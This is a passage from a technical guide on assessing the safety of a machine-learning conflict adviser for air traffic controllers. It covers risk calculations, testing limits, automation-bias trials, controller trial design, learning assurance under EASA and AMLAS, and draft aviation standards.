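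The FAA counts only proven measures as controls. On a strict reading, the first estimate, made before any trials, should therefore assume that controllers accept all of the tool's bad advice. That assumption gives 0.01 events a day even without shared faults, which makes both the Hazardous and the Catastrophic effects high risks. The team can use a lower acceptance rate once it has measured one with controllers.

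### Comparing the tool with unaided controllers

The tool also has to leave the operation at least as safe as the baseline. Suppose controllers working alone choose an unsafe solution in 1 of every 5,000 conflicts, and the adviser gives unsafe advice in 1 of every 1,000. The adviser makes unsafe choices five times as often as the controllers, but it can still reduce the number of unsafe instructions if controllers reject most of its unsafe advice and it prevents most of their own mistakes.

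Four quantities matter here:

- *b* is the share of conflicts in which an unaided controller chooses unsafely.
- *e* is the share of the tool's recommendations that are unsafe.
- *a* is the wrong-advice acceptance rate.
- *g* is the share of good recommendations after which the controller still gives an unsafe instruction.

The tool reduces unsafe instructions if:

*e × a + (1 − e) × g < b*

In the most favourable case, controllers never make mistakes after good advice, so *g* is zero and the acceptance rate has to stay below *b/e*, which is 20% here. In practice, a controller may misread a good suggestion, give it to the wrong aircraft or reject it for a worse idea. If such mistakes follow one in 10,000 good recommendations, the limit falls to about 10%, and the adviser in the worked estimate brings almost no benefit. If they follow one in 5,000, controllers make as many mistakes with good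 advice as they did alone, and the tool can't help unless they reject practically all of its bad advice.

The formula leaves out cases where controllers reject an unsafe suggestion and then choose another unsafe solution. If controllers choose unsafe solutions no more often in these cases than when working alone, this adds at most one unsafe instruction in five million recommendations. The team should add a term for these cases if trials show that bad advice uses up the time controllers need to find their own solution.

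The tool may also change the number of decisions. If 300 of the 1,000 daily recommendations concern pairs of aircraft that were never going to come too close, unaided controllers would have faced only 700 conflicts. Their expected number of unsafe choices is then 0.14 a day instead of 0.2, and the limit on acceptance falls from 20% to 14%, still assuming that *g* is zero.

A tool can also reduce the number of unsafe instructions but make the remaining ones harder to correct. In the example of 1,000 conflicts, with *g* at zero and 10% acceptance, unaided controllers give 0.2 unsafe instructions a day and controllers with the adviser give 0.1. Suppose later checks miss 1% of the controllers' own mistakes but 10.9% of the tool's. Unaided controllers then leave 0.002 unsafe instructions uncorrected a day, and controllers with the adviser leave 0.0109, more than five times as many. To break even,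 controllers would have to accept less than 2% of the bad advice. This comparison somewhat overstates the tool's disadvantage, because a wrong altitude report would mislead an unaided controller too. The team should work out the miss rate separately for each way of working, including the faults that affect both.

All of this concerns unsafe choices. Missed conflicts need a separate comparison, because the adviser could improve controllers' solutions and still make them slower to notice pairs it hasn't marked.

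### What testing can support

Running the tool on enough recorded traffic can establish its error rate if errors are fairly common. If the true rate of unsafe advice is 1 in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 independent trials all succeed is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. A tool that unreliable would seldom pass, so 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. In general, the number of failure-free trials needed at this confidence level is about three divided by the claimed rate. If one trial fails, the total needed to support the 1 in 1,000 claim rises from about 3,000 to about 4,700.

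For rare events, the number of trials needed quickly becomes impractical. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million failure-free trials, or 82 years of the adviser's recommendations. Supporting a rate below 1 in 1 billion takes more than 8,000 years. Simulation can run much faster than live traffic, but the team then has to show that the simulator produces the relevant rare situations at realistic rates.

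The trials also have to be independent. Ten snapshots of the same two aircraft, taken a few seconds apart, are closer to one trial than to ten. A team that adjusts the model after each failed test and tries again can no longer claim 95% confidence. If five versions all have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, and each is tested on a fresh set of 3,000 trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%.

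Random trials can also miss a weak area. In the earlier example, storms made up one case in a hundred, and the model made an error in one in 20 of those. 3,000 random trials would include about 30 storm cases, and the model would have about a one in five chance of passing them all. Even 30 successes would show only that the storm error rate is probably below about 1 in 10. The team needs a separate, much larger set of storm cases, and it should report that result alongside the average rather than as part of it.

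Direct tests cannot measure how often the rarest effects occur, so assessors must estimate this from events they can observe. For hazards too rare to have useful statistics, the FAA recommends modelling based, where possible, on observations such as radar tracks. It recommends relying on expert judgement alone only when every source of data has failed or the operation is entirely new. The 2023 FAA order allows teams to use precursors, such as losses of separation, to predict more severe effects. The adviser's team could measure unsafe advice, acceptance and missed corrections separately, then combine them. Each is common enough to study, but the combined result depends on how the failures are linked, which is the hardest part to test.

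### The dispute over probabilities

Some assessors doubt that a learned model's failures belong in this kind of calculation. Khlaaf's point about software applies here too. Faulty software fails systematically, whenever the conditions that trigger the fault occur, so Khlaaf considers it infeasible to measure its safety as if the failures were random.

The usual reply is that the conditions that trigger the fault vary. The tool may give the same wrong answer every time a certain traffic picture occurs, but that picture occurs only on some days, so unsafe advice still has a rate. That rate depends on the traffic mix as well as the tool, so it can change even if the software stays the same. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how well the tests represent future traffic. The numerical approach seems reasonable for a mature sector with years of recordings, but it is much weaker for a new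 route structure.

Assessors who use numbers can allow for some of this doubt with bounds and sensitivity analysis. They replace the best estimate with the highest rate the evidence permits, then vary each assumption to see whether the decision changes. EUROCONTROL asks assessors to review how sensitive the safety requirements are to the assumptions behind them.

In the worked estimate, raising the rate of unsafe advice to 1 in 200 makes uncorrected events five times as frequent, and so does raising acceptance to 50%. Adding the shared faults makes them 11 times as frequent. With all three changes, the estimate goes from one event every 2.7 years to about one every four days. Shared faults have the largest effect and would probably have the least evidence behind them, so the team should investigate them first. Bounds can also be too cautious. A team that assumes the worst about the tool and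 the best about unaided controllers could reject a tool that would have prevented accidents.

Other approaches leave likelihood out and rank a tool by how severe its effects could be and how much it influences the operator. The US military standard does this to decide how rigorous software development must be. This prevents a team from justifying less work with a tiny probability it has no evidence for. It also suits the early stages of a project, before trial results exist.

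But a ranking cannot show whether the adviser is safer than unaided controllers, because two models that do the same job get the same rank even if one is wrong once in 100 cases and the other once in 100,000. The method also relies on rigorous development to reduce the risk, but Khlaaf points out that many established techniques for building confidence in software, such as formal verification, don't carry over to learned models. Khlaaf still ranks hazards by frequency as well as severity.

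The FAA order accepts all kinds of data but ranks calculation above measurement and measurement above judgement, because judgement usually has the largest margin of error. If an analysis relies largely on judgement, the order does not allow a likelihood estimate below 1 in 10 billion flight hours. This limit is very generous, since no expert has the experience to tell an event that rare from one a thousand times more common.

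Under the FAA's method, the adviser's panel has to fill in the likelihood column. It could use severity and influence to decide how much evidence to demand, then use bounds to choose the likelihood class. Most classes span a factor of 100, so the panel doesn't need a precise figure, but it should be able to show that the highest rate consistent with its evidence falls within the chosen class. If that rate falls in a high-risk cell, the team has to collect more evidence or change the tool, even if its best estimate looks acceptable.

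## Measuring whether operators catch the tool's mistakes

In the worked estimate, controllers act on 10% of the conflict adviser's unsafe recommendations, but that figure was invented. To measure the real rate, the team has to watch controllers use the tool when it is wrong.

### Why the model's accuracy is not enough

An accurate model can do little to improve the performance of the people who use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar finding by Agarwal and colleagues in 2023, that AI predictions did not improve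 radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and overlooked how much the AI's evidence overlapped with their own.

The accuracy of the person and tool together is a better measure, but it can still hide a safety problem. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting AI advice that was right in 75% of cases. People followed 67.8% of the correct advice with the plainest interface and 77.4% with the richest. They also followed more of the wrong advice, with the share rising from 56.2% to 64.6%. They had become more inclined to agree with the tool, and because most of its advice was right, their overall accuracy still rose from about 62% to 67%.

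The trial has to report responses to good and bad advice separately. Rejecting a good suggestion from the conflict adviser usually wastes a little time, but accepting a bad one can turn two aircraft towards each other. A team that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the richer interface, which could be a mistake for this tool.

### Designing the trial

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that the adviser's team could copy in many respects. In a flight simulator, 32 professional pilots had to choose another airport when they could not reach their destination. They worked in four groups of eight, each with a different version of a planning aid. In the first scenario, the aid recommended a sensible airport, which gave the pilots a reason to trust it. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg and the aid recommended Hanover. This looked reasonable,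 but Hanover was filling up with flights diverted from Hamburg, and the aid did not take traffic into account. Six of the eight pilots who had only the recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did one of the eight without AI support.

The middle scenario, in which a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, showed why the trial needed a group without AI support. The aid recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this, because four pilots in an earlier focus group had said they would fly to Faro or back to Tenerife. In the trial, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots without AI support chose it too, so the result can't be taken as a sign of blind obedience to the aid.

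The adviser's trial needs controllers qualified for the sector, working on a realistic simulator with radio calls and handovers. Each controller should handle equivalent traffic with and without the tool. The team can vary the order, change the call signs and rotate the map so nobody recognises a conflict from an earlier session. Part of the trial should use heavy traffic. Rejecting advice should take as much effort as it would at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work.

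| Planted event | What the controller faces | What the team measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | A plausible heading that creates a second conflict | Whether the controller issues it, and how long any correction takes |
| Missing advice | Two converging aircraft that the tool has not marked | Time until the controller notices, and whether the two-minute alarm comes first |
| Frozen tool | A display that stops updating without warning | Time until the controller realises |
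| Visible outage | The tool stops in heavy traffic | Losses of separation, and time until the controller has the traffic under control |
| None | Good advice throughout | How often the controller still gives an unsafe instruction |

The outage test matters because a tool that helps more when it works may also do more harm when it stops. Wickens (2021) makes this argument about automation in general in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, based partly on an experiment with an imperfect air traffic conflict aid. The team should compare how controllers recover from the outage with how they handle the same traffic when they have had no tool at all.

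Simulator logs can supply most of these times. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz et al., 2025) used logs from a simulated chemical plant to separate reaction time (until the operator switches a valve to manual), response time (until the last adjustment) and recovery time (until the alarm clears). Separating these times would also help in assessing the adviser, because a controller may notice an outage at once but need several minutes to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic.

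The order of test conditions needs care. In the air traffic simulation described in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, controllers worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, then eight with ordinary equipment, then eight with automation that malfunctioned. Because the order was fixed, tiredness or practice could account for part of any difference between the phases.

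The hardest condition to meet is making errors as rare in the trial as they are in service. The adviser makes 50 recommendations per sector per day, or about 17 in an eight-hour shift. If one in 1,000 is unsafe, a controller sees one about every 60 shifts, which is too infrequent for any trial. The team might instead run three simulator days per controller, each with 30 recommendations, one of them wrong. Errors would still be 33 times as common as in service. Controllers who catch the first error may distrust every later recommendation, so the team should report responses to the first error separately.

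The planted errors should come from a large pool of mistakes the model made on recorded traffic, and different controllers should see different errors. If every controller sees the same three errors, the trial measures only how controllers respond to those three.

### How little 20 controllers can show

Suppose 20 controllers each receive three wrong recommendations, and together they act on six of the 60. The measured acceptance rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) of about 5% to 20%.

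Even this is too narrow, because it treats the 60 decisions as independent. A controller who checks one suggestion carefully will probably check the next one too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of decisions by

*1 + (m − 1) × r*

where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *r* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With *r* at 0.3, the 60 decisions are worth about 38 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 4% and 24%. Under the most favourable assumptions, the adviser reduces unsafe instructions only if acceptance stays below 20%, so this trial could not show whether the tool does more good than harm. If the controllers had rejected all 60 wrong recommendations, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 8%.

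Planting more errors per controller helps only to a limited extent, because each controller's decisions are correlated. Ten errors each would give 200 decisions, equivalent to about 54 independent ones, and the controllers would soon learn to expect mistakes. With this correlation, 20 controllers can never supply the equivalent of more than about 67 independent decisions, however many errors they see. To estimate a 10% rate to within three percentage points, the team would need about 205 controllers with three errors each.

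Few centres could release that many. Several centres could pool their trials, or the team could use the top of the interval in its risk estimate. Using 24% instead of 10% makes uncorrected events 2.4 times as frequent in the worked estimate.

The pilot trial has the same difficulty. Pilots with recommendations made the Hanover mistake six times as often as those without AI, but the interval around that ratio runs from 0.92 to 39. Zhang and colleagues have fair evidence, all from a single scenario, that recommendations made the mistake more common, but very little evidence of how much more common.

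### What studies of professionals have found

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 research review, as Siddique summarises it, traced both complacency and automation bias to the way attention works, though managers often put missed errors down to carelessness. An operator with several tasks gives less attention to the one the automation seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey found this pattern in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

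Some of the clearest early evidence comes from radiologists using computer-aided detection software, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts that wrong prompts made readers miss cancers they had found unaided. Povyakalo and colleagues later found that the software slightly helped weaker readers with the easier cancers but made the best readers worse at the difficult ones, a harm that an average over all readers can hide.

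In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

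More recent trials with language models show similar but smaller effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These physicians scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

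In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

Their data also show how much the choice of denominator matters. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. That is 35% of the cases in which the AI could mislead someone who already had the right answer, but only 2% of all 736 decisions. A supplier could accurately report the 2%, but it isn't the figure the safety assessment needs. The 35% is closer to the adviser's acceptance rate, but the denominator for that rate includes every wrong recommendation,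 even those shown to controllers who would have gone wrong anyway.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), time pressure made the errors caused by wrong AI advice larger but no more frequent. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved performance overall, but wrong advice overturned a correct estimate in about 7% of cases. A trial that recorded only whether controllers accepted bad advice would miss an increase in the size of errors, so the adviser's team should also measure how close the aircraft come to each other.

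Some professionals rely too little on the tool. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* kept 85.6% of their correct answers when the AI wrongly disagreed with them. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they took its advice only 10% of the time. A tool that its users ignore this often causes little harm but also brings little benefit.

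### Whether operators lose their skills

A trial before launch cannot show what happens to operators after a year with the tool. The best recent evidence on these long-term effects comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI software for some patients. In examinations without the software, the rate at which these doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop.

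Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software. The software helped the inexperienced doctors, raising the share of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm from 31.9% to 39.5%. After the researchers took it away, detection did not differ significantly from the starting level in either the inexperienced or the experienced group.

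The two results conflict less than they appear to. The confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the Polish one. Also, the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. As Pedersen and colleagues suggest, any loss may fade once people go back to working without AI.

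The Polish situation is the relevant one for the conflict adviser, since an outage would take the tool away from controllers who use it every day. The centre should test controllers without the tool before launch and again after six and twelve months. Giving the same tests at a centre that doesn't have the adviser would help, because controllers' skills can change for other reasons.

### Explaining the advice

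Explanations are probably the most popular remedy for misplaced trust, but the evidence that they work is weak. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no advice, but only slightly better than with unexplained AI advice. The studies with the highest risk of bias tended to report the largest gains.

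An explanation can make wrong advice more persuasive. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested different kinds of explanation with 85 doctors and medical students examining chest X-rays. Explanations in words led them to rely on the AI too much. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (August 2026) describes research into skin diagnosis led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to DHInsights, the explanations often made participants more confident in wrong answers, even when the researchers had made the explanations poor on purpose. Trained clinicians resisted the explanations much better than people without medical knowledge.

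Cited sources can have a similar effect. When the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. The researchers did not assign the support at random, so some of this gap may have arisen only because the more convincing errors also came with more convincing sources.

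The conflict adviser could explain that a turn "passes behind the crossing aircraft" even if it had overlooked a third aircraft. A list of the aircraft the tool took into account might be more useful, because the controller could notice that one was missing. In the diversion trial, 17 of the 32 pilots asked what exactly the system considered, while only three asked why it had given a particular recommendation. Nobody has shown that such a list makes operators less likely to accept wrong advice, so the team should test it as one arm of its trial.

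### Showing how sure the tool is

Confidence displays have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light confidence signal for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both cues, the trial cannot show which one helped.

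The traffic light combined ratings from three other language models, so it was partly independent of the advice it rated. A confidence score that the adviser calculated from its own inputs would lack that independence. If an aircraft reported the wrong altitude, the adviser could give wrong advice with a high confidence score, and a green light would make the operator less likely to catch the mistake.

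Controllers may also struggle to use a percentage. Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, ask what 80% on a controller's display would mean compared with 85% or 99%. A controller with half a minute to act has no time to work that out. A few categories, each with a stated response, would probably be easier to use.

A developer can instead have the tool withhold advice when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians but led them to miss more problems (false negatives). On the adviser's display, no advice already means no conflict, so if the tool withholds a suggestion, it should still mark the conflicting pair and show that it has no solution.

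### Asking the operator to decide first

Controllers who had to choose a solution before seeing the tool's could compare the two, but the evidence that this protects against the tool's mistakes is mixed. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested three ways of making people attempt the task before the AI's advice appeared, and none significantly improved overall performance. People who could ask for advice did so when they were unsure, and then followed it more readily, whether it was right or wrong.

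In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians always answered before seeing the AI's answer. They still abandoned more than a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, so recording a first answer evidently does not make people stick to it.

Thinking independently seems to help those who do it. In the diversion trial, only two of the eight pilots with recommendations thought of the traffic at Hanover, and both had set the recommendations aside to reason for themselves. Zhang and colleagues also tried an aid that flagged possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight and made recommendations only in an emergency. Three of the eight pilots with this version made the Hanover mistake, compared with six of the eight who had recommendations alone. The pilots with this version also decided about 82 seconds faster in the medical emergency. With groups this small, both differences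 could be due to chance.

The air traffic adviser could mark a conflict eight minutes ahead and wait before suggesting a solution, so that the controller has time to think of one first. In heavy traffic, this delay adds work when the controller is busiest, because they must decide on a solution and then compare it with the adviser's. The trial should therefore measure workload and late instructions with the delay, as well as how often controllers accept wrong suggestions.

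### Training on the tool's errors

General training about AI is not enough to ensure that operators catch the tool's mistakes. All 44 physicians in the trial with planted ChatGPT errors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to critically evaluate AI output, but the errors still had a large effect. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

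Telling people about a specific limit can also fail. The researchers told the pilots in the diversion trial that the AI used only the information in its table. The table did not include traffic, and six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked it.

Letting operators experience the failures may work better. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people on a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who met some of the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The training course for the adviser could include a dozen of the model's real mistakes, mixed with good advice and followed by an explanation of each. The effect may not last, because controllers could forget the training after 60 shifts without an error. Until the team has tested controllers some months after the course, a lasting effect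 remains an untested safety requirement.

### Signs that a trial is weak

Students often stand in for operators because they are cheaper and easier to recruit. The control-room experiment by Amazu and colleagues used 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 undergraduates on an air traffic simulation. Such experiments can show that an effect exists, but their rates may not apply to professionals. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that US military cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases and the general public in 9.0%. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) likewise found much weaker signs of automation bias among experts doing their own kind of work than among online workers paid to do unfamiliar tasks. Even so,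 a team can't assume that student results overstate how often professionals would miss a tool's mistakes, because students haven't had years of good service from the tool to make them trust it.

Planting too many errors distorts a trial in two ways. Operators who notice several mistakes in an hour stop trusting the tool, so the measured acceptance rate may be lower than it would be in service. Almost any tool will also look harmful when half of its advice is wrong, as it could be in both of the ChatGPT trials with planted errors. Those trials can show how physicians respond to an error, but not whether the tool would do more harm than good in a clinic.

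Without a comparison group, a study can make a tool look more helpful than it is. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, saw an AI's output and then read them again. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, mostly upwards, while their ratings changed in only 9.7%. No group read the images twice without AI, so a second look alone might have raised confidence as much.

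Satisfaction scores are the weakest evidence. Workshops and questionnaires can reveal confusing displays, and operators often foresee problems that designers have missed, but operators are poor at reporting what influences their own decisions. According to Zhang and colleagues, all the pilots in the diversion trial accepted the coloured highlights that marked possible problems at each airport, and one felt in charge of the system rather than controlled by it. Yet many found it hard to ignore a red mark for a slightly wet runway, although they knew the runway was fine. Four of the eight pilots who had highlights but no recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

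## Setting requirements and gathering evidence about the model

The team has to turn a hazard such as "the adviser may give unsafe but plausible advice" into requirements that a version of the tool could fail, because nobody can test a tool against the hazard statement itself. The team then has to gather evidence that the version entering service meets those requirements.

### From a hazard to a testable requirement

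Khlaaf separates system requirements, which describe what a system should do, from safety requirements, which limit the harm it may cause while doing it. For a self-driving car, one system requirement is to get into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared.

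The conflict adviser's system requirement is to propose a solution to each predicted conflict. Its safety requirement could be that no suggestion, if the pilot follows it normally, causes a loss of separation from any aircraft in the next eight minutes. No learned model will achieve this every time, so the requirement needs a maximum failure rate.

The team can derive that rate from the earlier comparison with unaided controllers, who choose unsafely in 1 of every 5,000 conflicts. With good advice they still go wrong once in 10,000. To break even, they can therefore act on at most one unsafe suggestion per 10,000 recommendations. The trial with 20 controllers could not rule out an acceptance rate of 24%, which gives:

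*0.0001 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 unsafe suggestion in 2,400*

The team wants the tool to do better than break even, so it sets the limit at 1 in 5,000. The model in the worked estimate doesn't meet this limit, at 1 in 1,000. But the limit applies to what reaches the controller's display, so the team can improve the model or block bad suggestions before they appear.

Meeting this limit would still not make the risk acceptable. If 10% of the accepted unsafe instructions involve a fault that also defeats the later checks, near collisions occur about 1.1 times per 10 million sector-hours, which is just inside the high-risk range. Cutting that share to 1% lowers the rate to about 0.2. Under the FAA's rule on common causes, a fatal collision caused by one wrong altitude report is unacceptable at any rate, so the team needs a second source of altitude data.

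| Part of the operation | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Model and automatic checks | At most 1 in 5,000 displayed suggestions is unsafe, in ordinary weather and separately in storms | 15,000 independent cases of each kind without a failure |
| Input data | No suggestion involves an aircraft until its pilot has confirmed the reported altitude by radio | Feed in wrong altitudes and count the suggestions that appear |
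| Interface | Each suggestion lists the aircraft that the tool took into account | Compare acceptance of wrong advice with and without the list |
| Procedure | The controller looks along the proposed path before speaking | Observe controllers in heavy traffic, at launch and months later |
| Training | Each controller practises on a dozen of the model's real errors | Retest with different errors after six months |

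The radio check would not catch an altitude report that goes wrong afterward, so the panel may want the check repeated. The measures in the last three rows should not lower the risk estimate until the tests show that they make operators less likely to accept bad advice.

The storm test is the hardest to carry out. The centre sees about ten storm cases a day, so collecting 15,000 would take about four years. The team could borrow recordings from other centres, simulate storms, or switch the tool off during storms. Switching it off would remove only 1% of its suggestions, but controllers would probably miss those the most.

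### Learning assurance, step by step

Nobody can trace a neural network's behaviour back to written requirements, so EASA asks for evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished software, an approach it calls learning assurance. Engineers draw the process as a W made of two Vs. In the first V, they prepare the data, train the model and test it. In the second, they install the model on the computer that will run it and test it again.

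Developers begin by defining the operating domain at two levels. They describe the conditions in which the whole system will work and then, in finer detail, the conditions for the model inside it, which may be narrower. For example, the sector stays open during storms, but the team may exclude storms from the model's domain. The permitted range of one condition can also depend on another, so the team might accept strong winds only in light traffic.

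*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* points out that EASA gives limited guidance on translating operational assumptions into evidence about a model. For example, a controller might say that storms push traffic off its usual routes, and developers need to turn that into something they can measure, such as the share of aircraft more than 20 miles from their planned route. Experts in air traffic control and in machine learning should both check that the measurement captures what the controller meant.

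The team next sets requirements for the data, including its accuracy, origin, labelling and protection from corruption. The data must also be complete and representative, and these two aims can conflict. To check completeness, developers can divide the operating domain into boxes and count the examples in each. Six conditions, each split into five ranges, make 15,625 boxes. A year of the adviser's traffic would average 23 cases per box, but most cases would fall into the boxes for ordinary conditions. A data set with enough storms to fill the rare boxes would overrepresent storms compared with real traffic. The team therefore needs one test set that matches real traffic and another that concentrates on rare conditions.

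Recorded traffic also doesn't show exactly where many of the aircraft heading for a conflict would have gone, because controllers turned them. Cleaning the data can remove cases the model needs to learn, such as an unusually fast climb that a developer mistakes for a recording error and deletes.

Developers then divide the data into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model, the validation set to tune it and choose between versions, and the test set only to verify the result. For safety-related uses, EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in the other two. The adviser's team should go further and assign whole days to each set, so that snapshots of the same encounter stay in one set.

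During training, the developers record the type of model, the learning algorithm, the settings, and the hardware and software they used. They also define the loss function, which is the score that training is designed to minimise. If this function weights all errors in predicted position equally, the model may become very accurate for aircraft that are far from any others and less accurate for aircraft that are close together.

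### How well results carry over to new data

EASA next asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on its training data. One standard bound on this gap is:

*gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *d* measures how flexible the model type is, and *δ* is the chance that the bound fails. A more flexible model can fit accidental patterns in its training data, so it needs more examples for the same assurance.

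If *d* is one million and the team has ten million examples, the formula limits the gap to about 55 percentage points, which is useless for a requirement of 1 in 5,000. A bound that tight would take about 520 trillion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and points to bounds based on testing, which do not depend on the model's complexity. In practice, the adviser's team still has to rely on testing with its 15,000 fresh cases.

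### Verifying the deployed version and keeping the trail

The version that passes these tests may differ from the one that runs in the control centre, because engineers often compress a model or round its numbers to make it faster. An error of a tenth of a mile hardly matters when two aircraft will pass 20 miles apart, but it could hide a conflict when the original model predicts 4.95 miles. EASA therefore has developers run the test set again on the deployed version. The adviser's team should also compare the two versions case by case, since they could have the same error rate but make different errors.

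Throughout the process, developers have to keep the data sets traceable to the original recordings and make every operation on the data reproducible. They also have to tell the safety assessors about any new requirement that arises during development. For example, a developer may fill gaps in a radar track by drawing a smooth line between the known points. That could hide a sudden turn, so the developer adds a rule that the tool must ignore tracks with long gaps. The tool could then miss a conflict involving one of those tracks, and the assessors need to add this hazard to the hazard table.

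### Building an argument with AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) takes a similar approach. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) describes it as a process for building a safety case for machine-learning components. Its six stages cover the scope, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment.

The main difference is that AMLAS has developers write an argument at each stage, linking a claim to its evidence. For the adviser, one claim might be that the training data adequately cover military activity. The count of examples in each box is evidence, but the developers must also explain why 200 examples in a box are enough. A reviewer who disagrees can challenge that explanation. AMLAS also keeps the verification data away from the model's developers, which makes it harder for them to tune the model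 to that data.

The team could plan its work around EASA's steps, which are closer to what its regulator will expect, and use AMLAS to write the part of the safety case about the model. AMLAS won't help the team assess whether controllers catch the model's mistakes. EASA covers that under human factors, separately from learning assurance.

### Two standards that are still drafts

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly developing one for machine learning, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware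 for neural networks, predicts that regulators will recognise the standard as a means of compliance.

The presentation describes Draft 7, which had received about 1,800 comments in an earlier ballot, so details may change. The draft covers aircraft and air traffic systems. It groups one or more models with the data processing they need into a "machine learning constituent", which developers can fit into an ordinary system design. The first edition covers only supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that finishes before the tool enters service. It leaves out human factors and information security, for which EUROCAE plans separate reports.

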